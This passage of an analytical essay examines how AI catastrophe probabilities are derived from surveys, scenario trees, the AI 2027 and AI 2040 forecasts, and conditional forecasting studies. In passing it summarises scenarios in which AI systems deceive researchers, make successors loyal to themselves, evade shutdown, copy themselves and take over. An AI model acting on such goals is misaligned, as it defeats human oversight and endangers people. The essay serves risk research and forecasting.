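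The median respondent gave 50% in total to the three scenarios about misaligned AI. In Christiano's 2023 figures, takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points, or 48%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because some of Christiano's damaged futures may not count as catastrophes caused by AI, and the easy-to-measure scenario includes losing only some influence over the future. Still, their similarity suggests that his emphasis on other dangers was fairly ordinary among people working on AI risk.

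Clarke and colleagues tried to keep the scenarios from overlapping. They excluded from the easy-to-measure scenario any case in which superintelligence or influence-seeking also occurs, and they excluded AI-driven war from misuse. The scenarios can still overlap. For example, AI systems might seize control during a war that AI had made more destructive, and a respondent could reasonably count this as either war or influence-seeking. One of the researchers later acknowledged limitations in how well the scenarios exclude one another.

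The residual scenario received the highest median. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never been written up in public. Adding up only the five named scenarios would have left out about a quarter of the average respondent's probability. If the proportions still hold, a premise chain for misaligned power-seeking would leave out considerably more.

The survey's answers are conditional on a catastrophe having happened, so they don't measure how likely one is. Finding the probability of a scenario requires multiplying its share by the overall risk of catastrophe. If misaligned AI has a 50% share, its probability is 10% when the overall risk is 20%, and 2% when the overall risk is 4%. Two researchers can therefore give identical answers in this survey and still differ fivefold on the probability of every scenario.

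The answers are also six years old. At the time, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since they first worked in the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that respondents may simply have come to expect another scenario to happen first, without finding a sudden rise of one dominant AI less plausible in itself.

### Ratings that look like probabilities

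Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, described the future along 14 dimensions, such as the speed of AI progress, the region of the world that develops advanced AI first and the strength of international rules. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, 47 in all by their count. They received 79 surveys rating how likely the conditions were and 42 rating the impact they would have on society and security. Respondents ranged from researchers at AI companies to members of online forums with only basic knowledge of the subject.

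The paper sometimes describes the likelihood ratings as percentages, but they aren't probabilities divided among the alternatives. For the arrival of AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks a person can, the average rating was 42 for less than 20 years, 66 for 20 to 40 years and 43 for more than 40 years, which add up to 151 rather than 100.

Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition independently, because several of the conditions depend on one another or can occur together. Even the periods overlap, since the shortest covers systems developed before 2040 and the middle one starts in 2035. Dividing each period's rating by their total of 151 gives 28%, 44% and 28%, but these are not the respondents' estimates. Kilian and colleagues didn't ask them to divide 100% among the periods, and they might have answered differently if asked to do so.

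The ratings can still show which conditions respondents found more plausible. Advanced AI shared among leading companies in several countries scored 66, compared with 38 for AI confined to one laboratory or government program. A jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes to days scored 45, while two versions of a slower but still rapid transition scored 55. So the respondents didn't regard one laboratory's sudden breakthrough as the most likely path, which fits the move away from the superintelligence scenario in the earlier survey. However, both groups collected their answers before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

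Kilian and colleagues then combine conditions in pairs by averaging their ratings, which takes the numbers further from probability. Human-level AI is rated 51 and a competitive transition 55, so they get a combined likelihood of 53. If these ratings were probabilities, the chance of both could be at most 51%, because two things can't both happen more often than the less likely one does. If the conditions were also independent, it would be 28%. Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, and averaging doesn't account for this, however many details there are.

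After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, Kilian and colleagues had 1,120 left, which they sorted by computer into four groups and developed into four futures. In "Balancing Act", progress is slow and countries turn inward. In "Accelerating Change", technology companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", intelligence emerges from many connected systems. In "Emergence", a sudden leap occurs in a non-Western country during an arms race, which they consider somewhat unlikely but very serious.

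Kilian and colleagues say that the four futures span the range of what is plausible, but the futures are not a partition, because an arms race with a sudden leap in the United States fits none of them exactly and there is no residual scenario to cover it. The impact ratings also don't supply the missing risk of catastrophe in each future. The sudden leap scored 88 for impact, which means that respondents expected severe effects on society and security, not that they saw an 88% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying likelihood by impact would therefore rank concerns rather than produce a p(doom). The researchers did not set out to predict a particular path, and their ratings are adequate for exploring possible futures, but it would be a mistake to put them into the formula for a scenario breakdown.

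### A tree without a total

In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Herrington and colleagues start from the formula and let readers supply the numbers. Users choose the danger and the period, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years, then enter a probability for each world and for catastrophe in that world. The team built the map in 2026 at AI Safety Camp, a research program, to give people who strongly disagree a common framework. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the probability of extinction below 0.01%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it above 99.99%.

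The tree first separates worlds in which AI makes the catastrophe more likely from worlds in which it doesn't. If AI does make it more likely, the danger comes mainly from either one AI or several. A single dangerous AI may or may not have an internal model of the harm it is causing, and if it has one, it may or may not expect the harm to occur. The tree therefore ends in five cases.

Each split is between something and its opposite, so the cases cover every possibility without overlapping, including any the group failed to imagine. The difficulty is deciding which case a possibility belongs to. Whether AI makes catastrophe more likely depends on a comparison with a world without AI, which nobody can observe. An AI that helps prevent pandemics but also helps terrorists design viruses has to be classified by its overall effect. Herrington and colleagues acknowledge that this split is hard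 to define and that they debated it among themselves.

Drawing the tree did change their minds about one route. While trying to separate the worlds, they noticed they had been assuming that a dangerous AI would want to cause harm. They then considered powerful, otherwise aligned systems that make a terrible mistake, and came to think this considerably more likely than they had before. They compare the idea that a very intelligent system wouldn't make such a mistake to a chimpanzee's belief that beings clever enough to reach the moon would never be foolish enough to cause climate change.

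The website can also show which disagreements matter most. A disagreement about the risk within a world matters in proportion to how likely that world is. In one example, two users estimate the chance of catastrophe when the danger comes from several AI systems, one at 10% and the other at 15%. Adopting the other's number would raise the more optimistic user's total by 2.2 points and lower the more pessimistic user's by 2.4. Since their estimates differ by 5 points, they must be giving this world probabilities of about 44% and 48%, respectively.

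The preset worldviews on the site are AI-generated guesses based on the public statements of prominent people, who haven't endorsed them. They are useful for trying out the tool but shouldn't be quoted as estimates. The 50% total shown after a reset doesn't reflect anyone's considered view either, because the reset button sets every value to 50%.

Several readers objected to the choice of branches. They wanted branches on how fast AI would improve, whether current alignment methods would keep working and whether governments would take the risk seriously. One thought that a strong enough treaty banning dangerous development mattered far more than whether the AI had a model of the catastrophe. Herrington replied that any structure meant for everyone will contain parts that seem essential to some people and meaningless to others.

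A numerical example illustrates the readers' objection. If a user thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance whether or not the AI understands what it is doing, the total from that branch is 20% however the user divides the probability between the two cases, so the split adds nothing. If the same user expects a 5% risk with a treaty and a 40% risk without one, the total depends heavily on the chance of a treaty, and a branch for it would show where the estimate comes from.

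## What probabilities stand behind forecasts with several endings?

Users of Herrington's map enter probabilities and have to imagine the stories themselves. In a branching forecast, the writers describe the future in detail up to a decision point, then follow two or more choices to different endings. Readers can see how each ending might come about, but the writers usually don't say how likely they think it is.

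To calculate the total risk of catastrophe from a forecast with several endings, someone must give each branch a probability and a risk of catastrophe, multiply the two, and add the results across branches, as in any scenario breakdown. A forecast with one good ending and one terrible one doesn't imply a 50% risk, since the writers may have added the good ending only to show that survival is possible.

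Each ending is also a single path. Suppose a story has ten important details, each 80% likely given the earlier ones. The chance that all ten come true is about 11%, so the writers can think the story is broadly right and still expect events to go differently. A risk estimate needs the probability of a wider class of futures, such as every race that ends in an AI takeover, and somebody has to decide which futures belong to that class.

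### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit, published the best-known branching forecast, AI 2027, in April 2025. Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, described it to Lawfare as a "scenario forecast" that goes month by month through "a concrete possible future".

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027. Its researchers then find evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is pursuing its own goals and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. A Chinese rival is only months behind. In October, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 at full speed or slow down and investigate.

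In the race ending, they keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but leave the underlying problem, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own goals. American leaders come to trust Agent-5 and, partly from fear of China, let it run more and more of the economy and the military. The American and Chinese AIs later negotiate a peace that serves the AIs rather than either country. In 2030, when robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

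In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and researchers catch it deceiving them and shut it down. They return to a design whose reasoning people can read, while the government pools the computing power of rival American companies to preserve the lead over China. The superintelligence they then build does what the committee wants. Humanity survives, but a very small group controls the most powerful technology ever built.

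Whether the second ending is a catastrophe depends on which event is being estimated. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, describes the likely outcome of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as "oligarchy or extinction" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Only the race ending is an AI takeover, but a lasting oligarchy could still be an existential catastrophe.

The authors gave neither ending a probability. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks they expected the race ending, and compares the other to a "hail mary pass" that shows survival is possible in theory. That may be right, but it tells us at most which ending they thought more likely.

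The date does have a probability attached to it. Hamamoto reports that when the authors started writing, Kokotajlo thought there was a roughly even chance that things would go at least as fast as in the story. By the time they finished, his median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. Both endings therefore depend on a pace that all the authors, by then, considered less likely than not.

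### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction, though the group thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to account for nearly all the world's AI chips, inspect each other's data centers and pause the training of new models. Research resumes in the open, at a controlled pace. In 2035 the two countries stop at AI that matches top human experts, and they use it to work on alignment. Superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, arrives in 2040.

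According to Astral Codex Ten, the story assumes that America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as the authors would expect. Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts of the plan, calls this "selective optimism" and complains that readers can't tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Kokotajlo accepts some of the blame. His rule is that everything apart from the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow from them. For instance, the government in the story pays Americans a dividend from AI wealth and foreigners a smaller one. He would prefer equal payments in the long run, but he doesn't expect them.

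Even under these assumptions, the plan can fail. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the most likely failure is that regulators wrongly approve a dangerous system, probably early on, before they have learned much. A separate branch covers this case. The next most likely failure, he said, is that the deal collapses, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan, and the race starts again.

At the 2029 decision point, the authors also sketch four alternatives:

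- Plan B: the United States sabotages China's AI projects and spends the time gained on safety.
- Plan C: the United States slows down by a few months, but never enough to let China win.
- Plan D: the companies race at close to full speed.
- Plan S: governments shut down the development of more capable AI.

Some of these shorter scenarios lack proper endings. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project announcement, one of the authors said they had let the scenarios trail off ambiguously. Plan B stops in 2031, with the president under pressure to choose between handing control to the AIs and escalating toward war. For Plans C and D, the authors refer readers to endings in AI 2027, the slowdown ending for C and the race ending for D. Because they give probabilities for the plans, this pairing is the closest they come to putting odds on those endings.

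### A rough floor of 43% to 48%

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5% to 20%. Even if Plan A happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He also believes humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions.

Let a be the probability of Plan A and r the risk if it doesn't happen. Then

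P(catastrophe) = a × 15% + (1 − a) × r

"More likely than not" means that r is at least 50%, if it applies to every future without Plan A. The total is then at least

- 20% × 15% + 80% × 50% = 43%, if Plan A has a 20% chance
- 5% × 15% + 95% × 50% = 48%, if Plan A has a 5% chance.

Nearly all of the total comes from the futures without Plan A. Doubling the risk under Plan A to 30% would add 3 percentage points in the first case and less than 1 in the second.

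The floor is rough because "total catastrophe" and "loss of control" are different events. People might lose control of AI and still live in tolerable conditions. If only four in five losses of control were total catastrophes, r would start at 40% and the floor would fall to between 35% and 39%. But a world war or a dictatorship could ruin the future while people still controlled their AI, and counting those cases would raise the floor. Kokotajlo lists both war and dictatorship among the five biggest problems with building superintelligence.

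Applying his view to every future without Plan A is also questionable, because he was talking about current conditions and those futures include a global shutdown and strict domestic regulation. Some may contain no superintelligence. If AI progress stalled in 20 of every 100 futures and those carried no risk, the floor would be 33% to 38%.

The range for Plan A is uncertain. Hamamoto gives 3% to 15%, taken from a supplement to the scenario. This range may differ because it covers a narrower event than "something like" Plan A. Using it would change the floor only slightly, to between 45% and 49%. Some of the authors reject the 50%, which matters much more.

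### What the authors' own odds add up to

The supplement contains nearly everything needed for a scenario breakdown. Five of its authors estimated how likely each plan is, and one of them, Lifland, also gave his median chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover if the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. He separated Plan C, in which only the leading company slows down, from C+, in which domestic regulation slows the whole American industry.

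The weights in this table are illustrative round numbers chosen from within the authors' ranges.

| Plan | Authors' range | Weight | Takeover risk (Lifland) | Points added to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deal with China | 3–15% | 10% | 28% | 2.8 |
| B: sabotage China | 8–15% | 10% | 50% | 5.0 |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 15% | 55% | 8.3 |
| C: leading company slows down | 10–20% | 15% | 60% | 9.0 |
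| D: race | 25–50% | 40% | 75% | 30.0 |
| Other, including Plan S | none reported | 10% | none reported | 0 to 10 |

The total risk of takeover is between 55% and 65%, depending on the residual scenario, and more than half of the lower figure comes from Plan D. But Lifland gives Plan D only 25%, 15 points less than this calculation assumes. If those points went to the residual scenario, the total could be between 44% and 69%. The residual includes Plan S, which the authors think might be better than Plan A, so its risk could well be low. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

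Kokotajlo's co-authors disagree with him and with one another. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover in a race run from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt, whose own Plans A to E are a separate set). Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 30% probability and Greenblatt gives it 28%, but it adds 27 points to Kokotajlo's total risk and only 13 to Greenblatt's. In Plan C, Kokotajlo and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, put the risk of takeover at roughly 70%, and Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Someone who thought the average risk outside Plan A was 30% would get a total of 27% to 29% instead of the 43% to 48% floor. The floor therefore follows from Kokotajlo's view, and it would be wrong to present it as the team's.

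Under Plan A, the authors' estimates of takeover risk are much closer together, ranging from 19% to 30%. All of them are higher than the 15% that Kokotajlo gives for total catastrophe, which also suggests that takeover and total catastrophe are different events.

The president chooses between the plans in 2029, but Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. By his estimate, then, there is about a 50% chance that the takeoff begins before the president chooses. He now wishes the story had started with American regulation and followed it with a deal with China, partly because a breakthrough could come while the two governments were still negotiating. A complete breakdown of the possible outcomes would need to include a takeoff that starts before any agreement.

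### Why the games don't supply the missing numbers

Kokotajlo's team has also run about 100 tabletop games about the future, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most games start a few months before AI research is automated. They usually end about a year later, with superintelligent AI that could easily take over if it were misaligned. In about ten games, the United States and China had already agreed informally to something like Plan A. These games went much better on average, though not always.

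In one game that failed, the governments limited computing power but didn't make research transparent. They made little progress on alignment, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice. In another game, people aligned the AI, but the American president became a dictator and split the world with China's leader.

Plan A fails in about three in ten of these games, but that share is not a reliable estimate of the real chance of failure. Whoever plays the AI decides whether it is aligned, so one player's choice settles the most important uncertainty. The starting positions are also assumptions, and some of the early games helped the team write AI 2027, so it is not surprising that they resemble it. The games can, however, reveal possibilities that nobody had planned for. In three or four of them, most of the world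 had shut down its data centers while a rogue AI moved between people's laptops and a secret government project raced ahead with smuggled chips, which is unlike any of the endings in AI 2027.

### Ten endings without odds

The AI Futures Project's two forecasts come from largely the same people, who expect superintelligence soon. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, covers a wider range in *The future of AI*, part of its *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* project. *The future of AI* charts five futures by speed and concentration, each with two endings.

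In "Plateau", for example, companies run short of good training data and AI agents keep failing at long tasks. In 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run five times larger than any before it. In the ending "A bright winter", the gamble fails and investment collapses, but people continue to find good uses for existing AI. In "Decentralised mayhem", the gamble succeeds. A rival then releases a similar model for anyone to download, and within months a research collective breaks its safeguards. Criminals use the uncensored versions to attack companies and city governments. Society survives, but people trust less and stay permanently on guard. In another scenario, "Big AI", a few companies dominate, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them.

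The Centre for Future Generations developed these scenarios from a systematic list of 25 factors, which it narrowed to nine, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries agree to restrict dangerous models. Each factor is either true or false, so there are 2⁹, or 512, combinations. These form a partition if the definitions are clear enough to decide every case. The team could in principle have given each combination a probability.

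They discarded the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into stories. They call the scenarios "not predictive", and selected them by judging plausibility and usefulness, without assigning probabilities. For example, they discarded the possibility that powerful models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy.

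That is sensible for planning, but it makes the endings unsuitable as a sample of possible futures. If a reader gave each of the ten a 10% chance, no probability would be left for a comparatively safe kind of future that the team considered plausible. The reader would also have to decide which endings count as catastrophes, including how bad a wave of cybercrime or a corporate monopoly must be to qualify.

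### What each set leaves out

AI 2027 has two endings, a race that leads to extinction and a slowdown that avoids it. It leaves out races that happen to go well and slowdowns that fail, so a reader who treated its endings as the only possibilities would conclude that slowing down always works. Lifland, however, gives a race a 25% chance of avoiding takeover and thinks Plan C, the modest slowdown, is more likely than not to end in takeover.

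AI 2040 offers more choices, but it still assumes that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if nobody slowed it down. thezvi says the strongest and loudest objection to the plan is that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon. Of the three forecasts, only the one from the Centre for Future Generations includes a full scenario in which AI progress stalls. In that scenario progress flattens by late 2026, which already looks doubtful. Kokotajlo notes that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete seems to have grown even faster than exponentially, though the usual test has become too easy to measure this well. A later stall remains possible, and a total risk estimate that ignores it will be too high.

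Readers of AI 2040 have suggested other missing branches. One pointed out that the American government never takes over the AI companies outright, though in Plan B it does merge their work into a single project under the president. Another proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines needed to rebuild them, so that if the treaty broke down, another race would still be 10 to 20 years away. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that it would give a secret project with a modest supply of chips a much greater advantage. Kokotajlo says there were too many possible deals to fit into one flowchart.

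### Why write stories, then?

AI 2040 estimates probabilities in a supplement, but it presents its plan through 90 pages of fiction rather than only a table. The AI Futures Project used the story to test the plan, a method it calls "scenario scrutiny". It argues that most policy proposals start to look less likely to work, or at least messier, once someone tries to write a detailed and believable account of their success. The group also wanted to work through events step by step rather than rely on abstractions such as "doom" or "utopia". Alexander adds a political reason for telling a story. People struggle to picture AI going well, and he hopes they will compare politicians' proposals with Plan A and ask for something at least as good.

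The Centre for Future Generations uses many endings so that policymakers can test a law or an investment against each one and find where it would fail. An unlikely ending may be as useful for this as a likely one. Vivid detail may also make an ending seem more probable than it is, which is a reason to judge its usefulness and its probability separately.

AI 2027 aimed more at prediction. It compared forecasting superhuman AI to forecasting a third world war, and argued that the attempt was worthwhile because working through the whole picture raises questions that people would otherwise miss, which is also why armies rehearse a conflict over Taiwan. The team also wanted to make concrete claims that others could check later. In August 2026 they estimated that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. This tests their timeline, but it can't show how likely either ending was,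 because the story's decision point is still a year away and only one outcome will happen.

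## What do conditional forecasting questions measure?

A conditional question isolates one branching point in a story like AI 2027, which nobody can score as a whole. It has the form "if X happens by a certain date, what is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe?", where X is something people can later check, such as the result of a safety test.

The answer to a conditional forecasting question is the probability of catastrophe if some event X happens. This is the risk in one of two scenarios, X and not X. If catastrophe can't happen without X, the answer can also be used in a chain of premises, because the risk without X is zero and the total risk is P(X) multiplied by the answer. Most of the events that forecasters use are warning signs rather than necessary steps, so calculating the total risk also requires an estimate of the risk without X.

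### Four numbers that have to fit together

By the law of total probability, a coherent forecaster's risks given X and given not X, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to their overall risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies how to make and use predictions, gives two illustrative cases. A forecaster who is worried about AI puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. They give some reassuring event a 20% chance, and would put the risk at 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. The numbers fit:

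20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 1.2% + 23.8% = 25%.

A skeptic puts the risk at 1% and gives some alarming event a 20% chance. The risk would be 3.37% if the event happened and 0.41% if it didn't. Weighting each figure by its probability again gives the original estimate: 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%.

Any three of the four numbers determine the fourth, and each limits the others. The skeptic can't put the risk given the event above 5%, because 20% × 5% already equals the full 1%. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of its forecasters initially gave answers implying that X and the catastrophe together were more likely than the catastrophe alone. The survey software checked for this and asked them to revise.

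The expected change in a coherent forecaster's risk estimate is therefore zero. The worried forecaster has a 20% chance of becoming much calmer and an 80% chance of becoming slightly more worried, and these changes cancel out on average. So the conditional answers measure how much a forecaster expects to learn from X, rather than providing a new estimate of the total risk.

### Looking for the most informative questions

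McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know which events forecasters would learn the most from. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-term predictions. In interviews of about an hour, participants first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then looked for events at three successive dates that were at least 10% likely and would raise their estimate a lot. The researchers offered $1,000 for the ideas that led to the best questions.

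A team of writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer, which was sometimes awkward. For example, one expert proposed the arrival of APS systems, as Carlsmith defines them, and this became the question of whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed.

The researchers scored each question by its value of information. Let p be the forecaster's current probability of catastrophe and q their probability after learning whether X happened. The gain from moving from p to q is

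D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

This is zero if the forecaster doesn't change their mind, and it grows with the size of the change. The value of information is the average gain over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. To make it easier to interpret, the researchers divide it by the value of being told outright whether the catastrophe will happen, which is −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). For the worried forecaster above,

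(0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057) / 0.562 = 5%.

Learning about X would remove about 5% of this forecaster's uncertainty. The skeptic's event scores about 9%. An event that would greatly change the forecast can still score close to zero if it is very unlikely.

After a quick first round to narrow the list, eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts each answered a random selection of questions, so each question had only four to six expert answers. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 17%. These are some of the scores.

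| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the dominant method in AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
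| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly general and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Questions about concrete harm were the most informative for the superforecasters, while questions about alignment were the most informative for the experts. Even the best question would leave the average expert with about 85% of their uncertainty and the average superforecaster with about 94%.

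The ranking is fragile because none of the differences in average score between questions was statistically significant, and single answers raised some averages a great deal. On average, the superforecasters said their risk estimate would rise 13-fold if AI cut many people off from money or voting by 2030. But one of them would raise it 100-fold, from 0.1% to 10%, while the other seven averaged roughly no change. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance, so half of their total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) came from scenarios in which it happens.

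Questions from the interviews were more informative to the superforecasters than popular ones from forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due in 2030, they were nine times as informative on average. The websites' users weren't trying to find signs of extinction risk, so their questions are a weak comparison. Still, the result suggests that the most discussed milestones, such as whether an AI passes a particular Turing test, are of little use in forecasting catastrophe.

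### Sixteen worlds from four questions

Scores for separate questions can't simply be added up, because one warning sign makes another more likely. McCaslin and colleagues therefore took four of the superforecasters' best questions, about lost access, pathogens, mass deaths and power-seeking, and listed all sixteen combinations of yes and no answers. Seven superforecasters estimated how likely each combination was and the risk of extinction if it occurred. Exactly one combination must occur, so together they form a complete scenario breakdown.

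The total risk was 0.94%. It would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%, if all four events happened, and would fall to about 0.3% if none did. The chance that the pathogen and mass-death questions would both resolve yes was 2.8%, and the risk in that case was 6.2%, so that case contributes about 0.17 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the total.

The same group's average had been 0.25% in July 2023, and they filled in the sixteen combinations mostly in February and March 2024. Two people had raised their estimates since July, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the average of the seven people. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the news or the exercise caused these changes. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers. They averaged the probabilities of the worlds and the risks within them separately,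 then multiplied the averages, which generally gives a different result from averaging each person's own total.

### How much of a disagreement can one question explain?

Conditional questions might also show why two people disagree. If they expect different things to happen by 2030 but would react to them in the same way, their views should converge as they see what happens. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, working in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had earlier put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project. Because the participants were chosen for their disagreement,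 the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

The event was narrower than what most of the estimates above call existential catastrophe. It covered extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's population stays below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count.

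| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They learned to summarize each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave policy responses to AI risk as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were taking more interest in AI. The concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% is therefore weak evidence that the skeptics persuaded anyone.

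The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", events by 2030 that might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the skeptics, who put little trust in theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. Years of AI progress without such a finding would reassure the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

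This sounds like a failure, but the arithmetic makes a large effect hard to achieve. Suppose the worried forecaster and the skeptic from the first example had the same event in mind. They start 24 points apart. If the event happens, they end up at 6.2% and 3.4%, less than 3 points apart. If it doesn't, the gap grows to about 29 points. The average is

20% × 2.8 + 80% × 29.3 = 24 points,

exactly where they started. The same is true of any event that both people consider equally likely, because neither expects to change their mind on average. (If the answer could reverse which of them is more worried, the average gap would be even larger.) Only an event whose own probability they dispute can be expected to bring them closer, so the 5% partly reflects how similar their expectations for the next few years were.

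Much of the disagreement seems to be about the more distant future. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. They roughly agreed about the technology in Carlsmith's chain but disagreed about the later steps. When asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

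The groups nearly agreed when the horizon was a thousand years and the set of bad outcomes was wider, with medians of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and very low human well-being. Since both the deadline and the event changed, the comparison doesn't show how much each mattered. Another question kept the 2100 deadline but changed the event to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The skeptics thought this much more likely than total ruin, but the two groups remained far apart. This suggests that the longer horizon explains much of the near-agreement, and that the skeptics expect many of the same dangers but much later.

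### Samotsvety's direct forecasts

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with very good track records, estimated the risk directly in 2022 rather than looking for cruxes. Most members had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and they had discussed it section by section over several meetings. In an earlier discussion, almost all of them seemed to think there was at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, which is close to Carlsmith's original figure. For the published forecasts, eleven members answered five questions directly instead of multiplying the probabilities of his premises. Three of the questions were conditional.

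| Event | Condition | All 11 members | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | no other catastrophe before APS systems arrive | 25% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 | 38% | 4% to 98% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | no other catastrophe before it arrives | 81% | 45% to 99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | none | 32% | 10% to 70% |
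| AGI by 2100 | none | 73% | 45% to 80% |

The group figures leave out the highest and lowest answers to each question and average the rest as odds, so a 90% answer counts as 9 to 1.

The 25% and the 38% are conditional on different things. The 25% excludes only futures in which something else, such as a nuclear war, strikes before APS systems exist. It still includes futures in which nobody ever builds them. The 38% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, and it covers every existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse. Calculating its contribution to the total risk requires the probability of AGI by 2070, which the group didn't publish. That probability should lie between their 32% for AGI within the next 20 years and their 73% for AGI by 2100. The contribution is then between 38% × 32% = 12% and 38% × 73% = 28%, and AGI that arrives after 2070 would add to the total. This is only a rough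 check, because a group's averages needn't be consistent with each other as one person's probabilities should be.

Many members were involved in effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI. Among the five who hadn't been highly engaged in it before they joined, the takeover figure was 14% and the conditional catastrophe figure was 23%. Five people are too few to show how much of the difference comes from the movement, but the choice of forecasters matters at least as much as the exact wording of a condition.

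### Conditional questions in public

In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute opened its questions to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting website Metaculus that runs until July 2100. Users can forecast whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They can also forecast the four indicator events that scored highest with the superforecasters. Each indicator has a conditional pair of questions, one on extinction if the event happens and another if it doesn't.

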